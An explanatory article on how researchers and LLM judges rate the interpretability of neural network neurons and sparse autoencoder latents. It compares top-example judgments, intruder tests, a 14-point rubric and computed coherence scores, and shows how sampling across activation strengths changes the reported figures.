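# What Raters Are Asked When They Judge Whether a Neural Network Feature Is Interpretable

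## What a rater sees when judging a latent

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers a neural network computes internally to learn how it produces its outputs. They commonly break this internal activity into thousands of small units and look for the kind of input that activates each one. They then report how many of the units people find interpretable. To produce that figure, a rater, often one of the paper's authors, looks at a page of text snippets and answers a question about them. Studies differ in what raters see and what they are asked.

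### Neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for each token. In an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, each position in the list corresponds to one neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation, or how strongly it responds to that token in its context.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one neuron that appears to fire only on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, and another that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic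 if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Whether concepts are unrelated is a human judgment. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot totally rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think that explanation is less simple.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If it is right, single neurons are the wrong units to inspect, and researchers have to compute better ones.

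### Latents

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the list of activations at one token, converts it into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the few entries that are not. Each entry in the longer list is a latent. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons in its MLP layer, and their main autoencoder has 4,096 latents. The conversion step, called the encoder, is

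$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activations and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$. The encoder first subtracts a fixed baseline $\mathbf{b}_d$ from $\mathbf{x}$. It then takes a weighted sum of the result, using row $i$ of $W_e$ as the weights, and adds an offset from $\mathbf{b}_e$. Finally, ReLU replaces any negative value with zero.

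A toy example with three neurons shows the effect. Let the baseline be (0.5, 0.5, 0), the latent's weights (2, −1, 1) and its offset −1.5. On a token where the neurons' activations are (2, 0.5, 1), subtracting the baseline leaves (1.5, 0, 1). The weighted sum is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and adding the offset gives the latent an activation of 2.5. On another token, the neurons' activations are (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The same steps give −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the latent does not fire.

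The autoencoder rebuilds the original list by multiplying each latent's activation by that latent's fixed direction, adding up the results and adding back the baseline. Training keeps both the squared error of the rebuilt list and the sum of the latents' activations low. Penalizing this sum drives most latents to zero on most tokens. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

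Neither quantity measures meaning. An autoencoder can rebuild its input well with latents that no human can make sense of, so a person has to inspect them. Papers often call a latent a "feature", which blurs the distinction between learned and interpretable a little. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any direction the autoencoder has learned, interpretable or not. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in the model's activity that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. "Latent" is the safer word for a unit that raters haven't yet judged.

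### The display

To examine a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder and record the latent's activation at every token. They then collect snippets in which the latent fires (has an activation above zero) and colour the tokens, using deeper shades for higher activations.

The details of the display vary, and they determine what a rater can notice. Elhage and colleagues, who were rating neurons, typically gave the rater one to two minutes with about 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each, shaded in red. They chose snippets in which the neuron fired strongly at some point. Bricken and colleagues shade in orange and draw examples from the whole activation range, divided into 11 equal intervals between zero and the latent's maximum. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use a simpler display of 32-token snippets,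 which marks the tokens where the latent fires but not how strongly it fires on each.

Some displays also list the output tokens that the latent makes more likely. Before a language model produces its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. A latent's logit weight for a token estimates how much the latent, when it fires, raises or lowers that token's logit. Bricken and colleagues compute this weight by multiplying the latent's direction by the model's output weights. This captures nearly the whole effect in their one-layer model because there are no later layers to change the latent's contribution. In a deeper model, later layers can also transform that contribution, and the list leaves out the resulting effects.

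Logit weights give the rater a second source of evidence. For example, the base64 neuron raises the probability of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowers the probability of common English words, as expected if the rater has interpreted the snippets correctly.

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such pages for many models. According to its *SAE Features*, a typical page shows the snippets with the highest activations, the tokens with the most positive and most negative logit weights, some basic statistics and often a machine-written explanation. One latent's positive list starts with "Dashboard", at a weight of 2.17, followed by variants such as "dashboards" and "DASH", which strongly suggest what the latent represents. The tokens on its negative list, including "wine", "Bitter" and "EconPapers", seem unrelated, and none has a weight below −0.36. The latent fires on 0.003%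 of tokens.

Most of these displays contain little or no text on which the latent doesn't fire. Elhage and colleagues point out this limitation in their own experiment. Their raters couldn't have distinguished a neuron that fires on only some instances of a pattern from one that fires on all of them, unless a missed instance appeared in the same snippet as a detected one. Neuronpedia's pages partly make up for this with a box where visitors can type their own text and see whether the latent fires.

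### A latent for words about the sea

The following invented display is for a latent whose highest activation anywhere is 9.8. In each snippet, the token the latent fires on is in bold. Real latents often fire on several neighbouring tokens, but this example shows only one per snippet for readability.

| Activation | Snippet |
|---|---|
| 9.8 | The trawler rolled as the **ocean** rose beneath it |
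| 7.6 | They sat on the sand until the **tide** turned |
| 5.2 | Gulls followed the ferry out of the **harbour** |
| 2.3 | A **wave** of refunds hit the airline in March |
| 0.6 | The **current** treasurer resigned on Monday |

Under the snippets, the display lists the tokens with the highest logit weights: "waters", "shore", "breeze", "floor".

Suppose a study shows its raters only the top of this table and asks whether the examples share a theme. Sharing a theme is called coherence, and the sea latent clearly has it. The raters don't have to decide how to interpret the airline's refunds, because they don't see them.

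When raters see all five rows, a study can ask them a harder question about consistency across strengths, which is whether one interpretation holds from the strongest activations down to the weakest. "Wave" is a metaphor in the fourth row, and "current" in the fifth means "present". A strict rater would say that the theme no longer holds. A more generous one might widen it to "words that have a nautical sense, whichever sense the writer intends", which fits every row but is vaguer and slightly odd. It is not obvious how much the bottom rows should count. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so getting those right matters most. They also warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who inspects only the top examples, and that weaker examples show they are not.

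*Can you say in a few words what the latent responds to?* Here the rater has to produce a label, such as "words about the sea". Describability is close to coherence, but a latent can seem coherent without being easy to describe, since people sometimes see that a set of examples belongs together and still cannot say what unites them. Paulo and Belrose object to requiring a label. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell text that activates it from text that does not.

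Their alternative is an intruder test, in which the rater is asked which example is the odd one out. For the sea latent, the rater would see four snippets on which it fires, without the activation values, and a fifth on which it is silent, such as "The committee approved the **budget** without debate". A random token in the fifth is highlighted so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the intruder. The budget snippet is easy to spot among snippets about oceans and tides, but it would blend in if the other four all came from the weak end of the activation range, like those mentioning refunds and the treasurer. The verdict therefore depends on which part of the range the examples come from. Paulo and Belrose take all four from the same randomly chosen tenth of it.

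The last question tests predictability. Someone who has only the label, and has never seen the snippets, is asked where or how strongly the latent will fire on new text. Given the label "words about the sea" and the sentence "The current editor grew up beside a lagoon", they will mark "lagoon" and pass over "current". If the latent actually fires weakly on "current" and not at all on "lagoon", they have made two mistakes, even though the label describes the top three rows well.

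### What a reported figure refers to

The same latent can pass or fail depending on what the rater had to do, and this affects the published numbers. Elhage and colleagues report that about 35% of neurons in ordinary models were interpretable, against about 60% in most of the models they had redesigned for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues report a median rubric score of 12 out of 14 for the activation intervals of their latents, and a median of 0 for neurons. In the intruder test of Paulo and Belrose, people picked the intruder correctly 65% of the time on average, where guessing would give 20%. This does not mean that 65% of the latents are interpretable. None of these three measures can be converted into another.

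Raters can apply different standards even when they are asked the same question. In an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, two annotators found roughly 40% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable and a third found roughly 20%, though all had the same written instructions. When they discussed it afterwards, the third annotator seemed to have held a higher standard and been less willing to ignore small activations, and so had in effect answered a somewhat different question.

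The threshold for calling a latent interpretable also affects how many latents qualify. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies an intruder test to 141 latents from a model of protein structure. In its reported results, a latent counts as interpretable if accuracy on it reaches 0.5, where chance is 0.2. The accompanying code also stores a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly above chance, which 61 of the 141 latents (43%) meet. With the same latents and answers, the stricter threshold can't give a higher share and may give a lower one.

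When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters decide whether latents had an explanation, they wrote that there was "no consensus on how to gauge" how interpretable a latent is. A year later, Paulo and Belrose found only "weak consensus" on benchmarks, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues called the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge. They propose three measures for human evaluation: whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation, whether an explanation helps them repair the model's errors, and whether different people interpret the same explanation in the same way. None of these measures tests whether a latent's strongest examples share a theme, which is what raters had to decide in 2022.

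## Interpretable as one theme in the strongest examples

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked raters only about the strongest examples for a practical reason. They wanted to know whether a neuron's activations reliably correspond to "a coherent, articulable property of the input", but determining that for even one neuron is slow. An earlier group had needed two papers and seven lines of evidence for a handful of neurons that detect curves in images. Comparing whole models this way would take too long, so Elhage's team asked a less ambitious question, whether a person could find a plausible interpretation of the neuron in a minute or two.

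Judging neurons quickly by their strongest examples lets a few people rate hundreds of them from several models, and their answers probably correlate with those a long investigation would give. Being easy to understand is also useful in itself. Large language models have millions of neurons, and one that takes a month to understand isn't much help to someone trying to work out how thousands of them function together, even if it has a single meaning.

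### The Softmax Linear Units experiment

Elhage and colleagues were testing a change to the network itself. They had replaced the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, with one they called a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share barely changes a neuron that stands out, but shrinks activity spread across many neurons. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the network to represent each concept with its own neuron.

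The raters, who co-wrote the paper, had to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. Examples in the instructions were the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music. If each of the roughly 20 snippets contains one strong firing, about 16 have to fit the rule or category, and the rest can be about anything.

The raters judged 660 neurons in random order, without knowing which model each one came from. At each of five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers, they judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model. The remaining 60 came from a control model.

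The gap between about 35% and 60% held only in models of up to 40 layers. At 64 layers, raters accepted 33% of the ordinary neurons and 42% of the SoLU neurons. Each group had 60 neurons, so they accepted about 20 and 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank. They suggest, among other explanations, that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. In that case the neurons would still be interpretable, but the test would no longer detect it.

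All three annotators accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, but the one with the higher bar accepted fewer neurons from the ordinary models. The measured benefit of SoLU was therefore 40 percentage points under the stricter standard, rather than 20. The paper cautions against reading much into this, since it rests on one person.

Elhage and colleagues expected raters to miss some simple, correct explanations in the time they had, and to accept some apparent themes that closer inspection would disprove. The lack of negative examples makes the second error more likely.

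Other experiments have this problem too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes what may be the most common way to check a label, in which people see a neuron's most activating inputs and judge whether the label fits them. The score is the share of those inputs that contain the concept, so other inputs cannot affect it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) calls the method flawed for this reason and because it ignores the neuron's lower activations.

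### Small activations

In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about their measure, because top examples only show whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when someone is trying to make the large activations monosemantic. They still find the top examples informative about which concept a neuron represents most strongly. But they think the measure is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim at monosemantic models, which is what they had used it for. Their follow-up work has raters score examples from the whole activation range.

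The original paper already contained a reason for doubt. SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. An extra LayerNorm, which rescales each list of activations to a standard spread, restored the lost performance, but the raters saw the activations from before this step.

An invented layer of eight neurons shows why that matters. On one token, a concept activates one neuron at 4 and leaves the rest at 0. On another token, a different concept activates four neurons at 1 each and leaves the rest at 0. After SoLU, the first concept's neuron is at about 3.5 and the second concept's neurons are at about 0.18, nearly twenty times lower. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of each token's eight values and divides by their standard deviation, which brings the two activations to about 2.6 and 1.0. The rest of the network therefore receives the second concept at a usable strength,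 but a rater who looks at strong activations before LayerNorm would rarely see it.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models do this. One of them took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This informal check is weak evidence by itself, because it covered only one neuron and the person sorting knew which examples were which, but the recovery in performance also supports their suspicion.

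The stricter annotator was less willing to ignore small activations, and SoLU shrinks these before any rater sees them. Some of the 40-point gain in that annotator's figures may therefore have come from SoLU making activations that didn't fit the theme harder to notice.

Raters who see only a unit's strongest examples also miss more when weaker activations account for more of the unit's impact. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measured this in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The 100 images that activate a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for about 1.5% of its impact. That is more than seven times the average impact per image, but the other images still accounted for over 98% of the total.

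### The same neuron on different text

A feature's strongest examples can suggest different meanings depending on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

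Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples began with a date and then reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In its top examples from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A rater who saw only one of these sets would find a clear theme and have no reason to doubt it.

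To find out how common this was, the team had two annotators examine each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons), or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
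| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Across four datasets, the annotators identified an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The result for random directions is perhaps more damaging, because if an arbitrary mixture of neurons passes as often as a single neuron does, passing is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest out change with the dataset. Some sentences are extreme in many directions at once. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most extreme sentences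 didn't make the illusion go away.

They also blame the annotators, who differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. One found 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

These results don't carry over directly to the 2022 experiment. BERT's neurons here have one value for a whole sentence, while a language model's MLP neurons have one for each token. A pattern also had to appear in only three of the ten sentences, a lower requirement than the 80% rule. The patterns found for neurons covered 6.8 sentences on average, which would fall short of that rule. The raters in 2022 rejected most ordinary neurons, so they evidently didn't find a theme in every set of examples.

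A higher threshold wouldn't have helped with neuron 221, though, if all ten of its Quora sentences were about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the search on several datasets, and they did find some patterns that hold across datasets. They counted how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is well above what chance would produce.

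### Computing coherence

Some recent work replaces the rater's impression with a formula. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define a MonoSemanticity Score for units that respond to images. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

$$\mathrm{MS}^k=\frac{\sum_{n<m} r^k_{nm}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} r^k_{nm}}, \qquad r^k_{nm}=\tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m$$

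Here $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The term $\tilde a^k_n$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The weight $r^k_{nm}$ is the product of the two images' activations.

Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots, 0.1 on a picture of a ruler and 0 on a picture of a blank wall. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler picture. The three pairs without the wall have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and every pair with the wall has a weight of zero. The score is (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008) / 0.98, or about 0.75. If the ruler's activation were 0.9, the score would fall to about 0.36.

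So far, the score matches the judgment of a rater who looks mainly at the top examples. But it sums over all pairs, so many weak activations can outweigh a few strong ones. If we replace the one ruler with a hundred unrelated pictures, each with an activation of 0.1, and set the similarity to 0.1 for every pair except the parrots, the score drops to 0.11. A rater looking at the strongest examples would still see parrots.

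In the preprint version of the paper, the original neurons in the last layer of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, have an average score of 0.0135, and the highest and lowest scores both round to 0.01. This is probably because, after rescaling, an ordinary neuron has a middling activation on most images, so its score is close to the average similarity of any two images, whatever its top examples look like. Latents don't have this problem because they are zero on most images. The large gap between neurons and latents therefore reflects sparsity as well as meaning.

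Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgment in 1,000 questions, each answered by three people from a pool of 71. Raters saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated a different unit, and were asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The majority chose the unit with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

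The researchers chose pairs to cover small and large score gaps about equally. Most latents have low scores, with averages around 0.2 in the last layer, so two latents picked at random would usually have closer scores, and overall agreement would probably be lower. The participants also saw only top images, so the study supports the score as a measure of coherence in the strongest examples but doesn't test it on weak ones.

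The score also depends on the image model. The same original neurons average 0.48 instead of 0.0135 when a version of CLIP computes the similarities. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that CLIP gives two arbitrary images an average similarity of 0.52, while DINOv3, another image model, gives 0.07. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that a unit is fairly focused or not focused at all, depending on the image model.

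Their alternative treats two images as similar if they activate many of the same latents, so it needs no outside model. A latent whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05 on this measure, compared with about 0.3 on the MonoSemanticity Score. The drawback is that image similarity now depends on the autoencoder being assessed.

### Coherence scales for language models

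For text, researchers can also show the examples to a language model and ask it for a rating. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to test a type of autoencoder that stores far fewer numbers than a standard one. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each latent's 15 most activating contexts, in windows of 16 tokens. The models rated coherence from 1 (unrelated activations) to 5 (a clear unifying theme) and proposed a label of one to three words, or answered that there was no clear concept. Neither model was told which autoencoder a latent came from.

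| Autoencoder | Latents | Mean coherence | Given a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 | 3.59 | 100% |
| Expander, moderately compressed | 25 | 3.72 | 96% |
| Expander, heavily compressed | 25 | 2.83 | 84% |

The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. The two judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they mostly agreed on which latents were more coherent. We can't tell from this agreement whether a theme continues below the top 15 contexts, because neither judge saw any others.

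Other scales set different thresholds. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a judge gives 3 out of 5 for consistency when there is a recurring pattern but "substantial mixed evidence", and 2 when only a minority of the examples share a plausible pattern. The judge in *fmxcoders* (2026) sees a latent's top tokens and gives one score from 0 to 1 for a high-level concept and another for a surface pattern. A latent counts as semantic only if its concept score is above 0.7 and its surface score is below 0.3. A latent that fires only on the word "apple" would probably fail, although Elhage and colleagues used that word as an example of a rule that makes a neuron interpretable.

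A rating scale also doesn't specify how high a latent must score to count as interpretable. The heavily compressed autoencoder averaged below the midpoint of Mendoza-Smith's scale, yet the judges labeled 84% of its latents. It is nearly as interpretable as the standard autoencoder when measured by the share of latents labeled, but its average coherence rating is about three quarters of a point lower.

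## Interpretable as one meaning from weak to strong activations

Requiring one interpretation to fit a latent's weak, medium and strong activations is stricter than requiring a shared theme in its strongest examples. Elhage's team switched to the stricter requirement after losing confidence in its own ratings of top examples.

Some units have a clear meaning at high activations but not at low ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one such latent from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. In the top seven deciles of its activations, the latent fires inside docstrings, the explanatory text that programmers put in Python code. In the bottom three, it fires in a wide range of text that isn't code. A unit can also have a second theme at lower activations.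 One image-recognition neuron in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A rater might connect the two through dog sleds, but would be unlikely to predict the dogs from the top images alone.

### The 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues turned this requirement into a scoring rubric. The rater first forms an interpretation of the unit from examples in all 11 activation intervals and from the tokens with the highest logit weights. The rater then gives five ratings, which add up to the score.

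| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Consistency of the highlighted tokens with the interpretation | 0–5 |
| Consistency of the positive logit weights with the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Separation in size between logit weights that fit and those that don't | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

These maxima add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14. The rater awards the separation point when there is a gap in size between the positive logit weights that fit the interpretation and those that don't. A latent with full marks for logit consistency has no weights that don't fit, so it gets 0 for separation and ties on these two ratings with a latent that gets 2 for consistency and 1 for separation. The last rating seems to measure how narrow the interpretation is ("DNA sequences" is narrower than "technical text"), not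 the share of firings it fits.

Adam Jermyn, who co-authored the paper and was one of the rubric's two designers, did all the scoring, blinded. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, judging each interval separately against the interpretation of the whole unit. The team had already excluded 460 of the autoencoder's 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and had other odd properties. The team's informal impression was that almost none of the very rare latents are interpretable, so the scores probably describe the more interpretable part of the dictionary.

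The median of 0 for neurons means Jermyn usually couldn't form any hypothesis about them. At the median of 12 for latent intervals, he had a confident and specific hypothesis that fit both the tokens and the logit weights. Bricken and colleagues call latents "quite interpretable" above a score of 8, a threshold they describe as very subjective. They also found that intervals with higher activations were more consistent with the interpretation than those with lower activations.

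However, the median of 12 is taken over intervals, not latents, and Jermyn scored an average of only about 2.5 of the 11 possible intervals per unit. The experiment therefore shows that a typical interval fits its latent's interpretation well, but not how many latents keep one meaning from strong to weak activations.

The total also mixes several criteria. Suppose two latents both score 8:

| Latent | Confidence | Tokens | Logits | Separation | Specificity | Total |
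|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The rater is sure of the interpretation of latent A, and every highlighted token fits it, but the interpretation is so broad that this fit means little, and the output tokens don't fit it at all. The rater is unsure of the interpretation of latent B, but it is narrower and fits most of what the latent does. Someone who equates interpretability with consistency would prefer A, but B would be the better choice for someone who wants to know what the latent contributes to the model's output.

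Only the token rating depends directly on whether the examples in an interval fit the interpretation. Under the rubric, an interval where none fit can still score 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 9, above the threshold. Jermyn may never have given such a combination, though, since a rater who saw so many examples that didn't fit would probably lose confidence in the interpretation.

A rater can also gain consistency by choosing a less specific interpretation. If the rater interprets the invented sea latent as "words about the sea", its strongest interval might score 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14 and its weakest 9. With the wider "words that have a nautical sense", every interval might score 2 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 12. Neither interpretation is wrong, but the wider one removes the drop in score from strong to weak activations that the intervals are meant to reveal.

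The logit ratings are still worth including. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the language model with its weights shuffled, which erased what it had learned. Many of the resulting latents each fired on a single token, even in their weakest intervals. A rater who checked only consistency across strengths would have to give them full marks. But their logit weights made no sense, so they could get at most 11 under the full rubric, and as a group they scored below the latents from the real model.

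### Equal intervals and equal counts

A study that covers the whole range also has to decide how much each part of it counts. Most latents fire weakly far more often than strongly. If the sea latent fires 1,000 times in some body of text, its activations might look like this:

| Activation | Intervals | Firings | Mean activation | Firings that fit "words about the sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 1 | 700 | 0.4 | 10% |
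| 0.9 to 2.7 | 2 | 200 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 2.7 to 9.8 | 8 | 100 | 5.0 | 100% |

A study can correctly report three different figures for how well the label fits this latent, depending on how it samples or weights the firings. If it samples equally from the 11 intervals, as Bricken and colleagues did, the label fits (0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 1) / 11, or 83% of the examples. If it samples equally from deciles, which hold 100 firings each, the label fits 27%, because the seven lowest deciles all lie inside the weakest interval. If it weights each firing by its activation, the label fits 63% of the total activation, or 28 + 160 + 500 = 688 out of 280 + 320 + 500 = 1,100.

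Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which a computer can identify from the characters. Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. A rater would probably call the weakest firings inconsistent, since three quarters of them aren't on Arabic. But only 0.13% of the training text is Arabic, so the share among these firings is still about 190 times the usual one, which makes a weak firing evidence of Arabic, though not reliable evidence. Weighted by activation, most of the latent's contribution comes from Arabic text.

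The choice also affects a much better-known latent, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 of the latent's activations, and rated the strong ones as highly consistent with it.

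According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique that uses the same ratings, the text at the latent's median firing was "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure. The post compares the label to naming water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate about an extreme case but misleading about the rest. It objects to evenly spaced intervals because they hide how rare the strong activations are, and proposes printing each interval's share of all firings beside its examples. This would be an easy improvement, and would let a rater see that the top eight intervals of the sea latent hold only a tenth of its firings.

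### Comparing one strength with another

Paulo and Belrose took the firing examples in each intruder test from a single decile, so they could also calculate accuracy for each decile. People averaged 78% in the highest deciles, compared with 65% overall. Accuracy was up to 20 points higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but it was still well above chance in the lowest.

They also sorted the latents into five groups by overall accuracy. The best group stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, while accuracy in the other groups fell more steeply from the top decile to the bottom. The sorting partly explains this, since a latent needs high accuracy in most deciles to enter the best group.

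Averaging across deciles can hide the drop. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* uses six trials in each decile for which a latent has examples and averages them into one score. A latent with 90% accuracy in its upper five deciles and 20% (chance level) in its lower five would average 55% and pass the study's 50% threshold.

Even high accuracy in every decile doesn't show that the meaning stays the same. The neuron for snow and dogs could pass an image version of this test at both strengths, because an unrelated picture would stand out among four skiers or four dogs. To tell whether meaning changes with strength, a rater has to compare examples from different strengths directly.

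Paulo and Belrose did this with a modified test in which all five examples make the latent fire, but one, the intruder, comes from a different activation decile. They predicted that if a latent has one meaning that is either present or absent, examples from all deciles should look alike, and accuracy should be near 20%. If its meaning comes in degrees, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. Accuracy also shouldn't depend on whether the intruder is a weak example among strong ones or the reverse.

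The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked the intruder 51% of the time when the intruder came from the lowest decile and the other four examples came from the highest. Its accuracy fell to about 13%, which is worse than chance, when the intruder came from a high decile and the other four came from a low one. It almost never beat chance when the four came from low deciles.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't have a single meaning that is either present or absent, because Llama could often tell the activation deciles apart. They don't find clear evidence for meanings that come in degrees either, because the results are so lopsided. Llama was less accurate than when the intruder was text that didn't activate the latent, which suggests that weak activations still share something with strong ones.

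They don't explain the 13%. Perhaps the four weak examples often have no visible theme, so the strong example looks the most typical of the five and Llama picks one of the others. If so, the usual problem at low activations is vagueness. If the weak examples shared a clear second theme, the strong one would be easy to spot, like a picture of a skier among four pictures of dogs. Llama may also have missed changes in meaning that a person would notice.

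A cruder comparison shows a similar pattern. Paulo and Belrose used a small model to turn each snippet into a list of numbers, then checked whether snippets from the same decile had more similar lists than snippets from different deciles. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, most pairs of deciles scored close to 0.5, but pairs that included the highest decile scored 0.64 to 0.70. The lists depend little on which token is active, so the comparison probably misses differences among the other deciles. Still, the highest decile, which supplies the examples for a test of top activations, seems to be the least representative.

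### Why weak activations fit less well

Weak activations sometimes fail to match a label because the label is too strict. Bricken and colleagues compared a latent for DNA with a computed check for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two often disagreed at low activations, but in all but two of the disagreements they looked at, the latent was indicating a real DNA sequence that the check had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The latent also fired on part of the prefix "5'-", which isn't DNA but signals that DNA comes next. A rater with an equally strict label would have counted these activations as failures.

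#### A direction slightly off the true one

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent may lie at "a slight angle" to the direction the model uses for a concept. Suppose the model represents the sea and banking in perpendicular directions, and the latent has an offset of −1 and points 10 degrees away from the sea towards banking. A token that represents the sea at strength 10 gives the latent an activation of 10 × cos 10° − 1, or about 8.8. One that represents banking at the same strength gives it 10 × sin 10° − 1, or about 0.7. If the latent pointed exactly towards the sea, banking would give −1, which ReLU turns into zero. A small error in direction therefore makes the latent fire weakly on strong cases of an unrelated concept, but barely affects its strongest activations.

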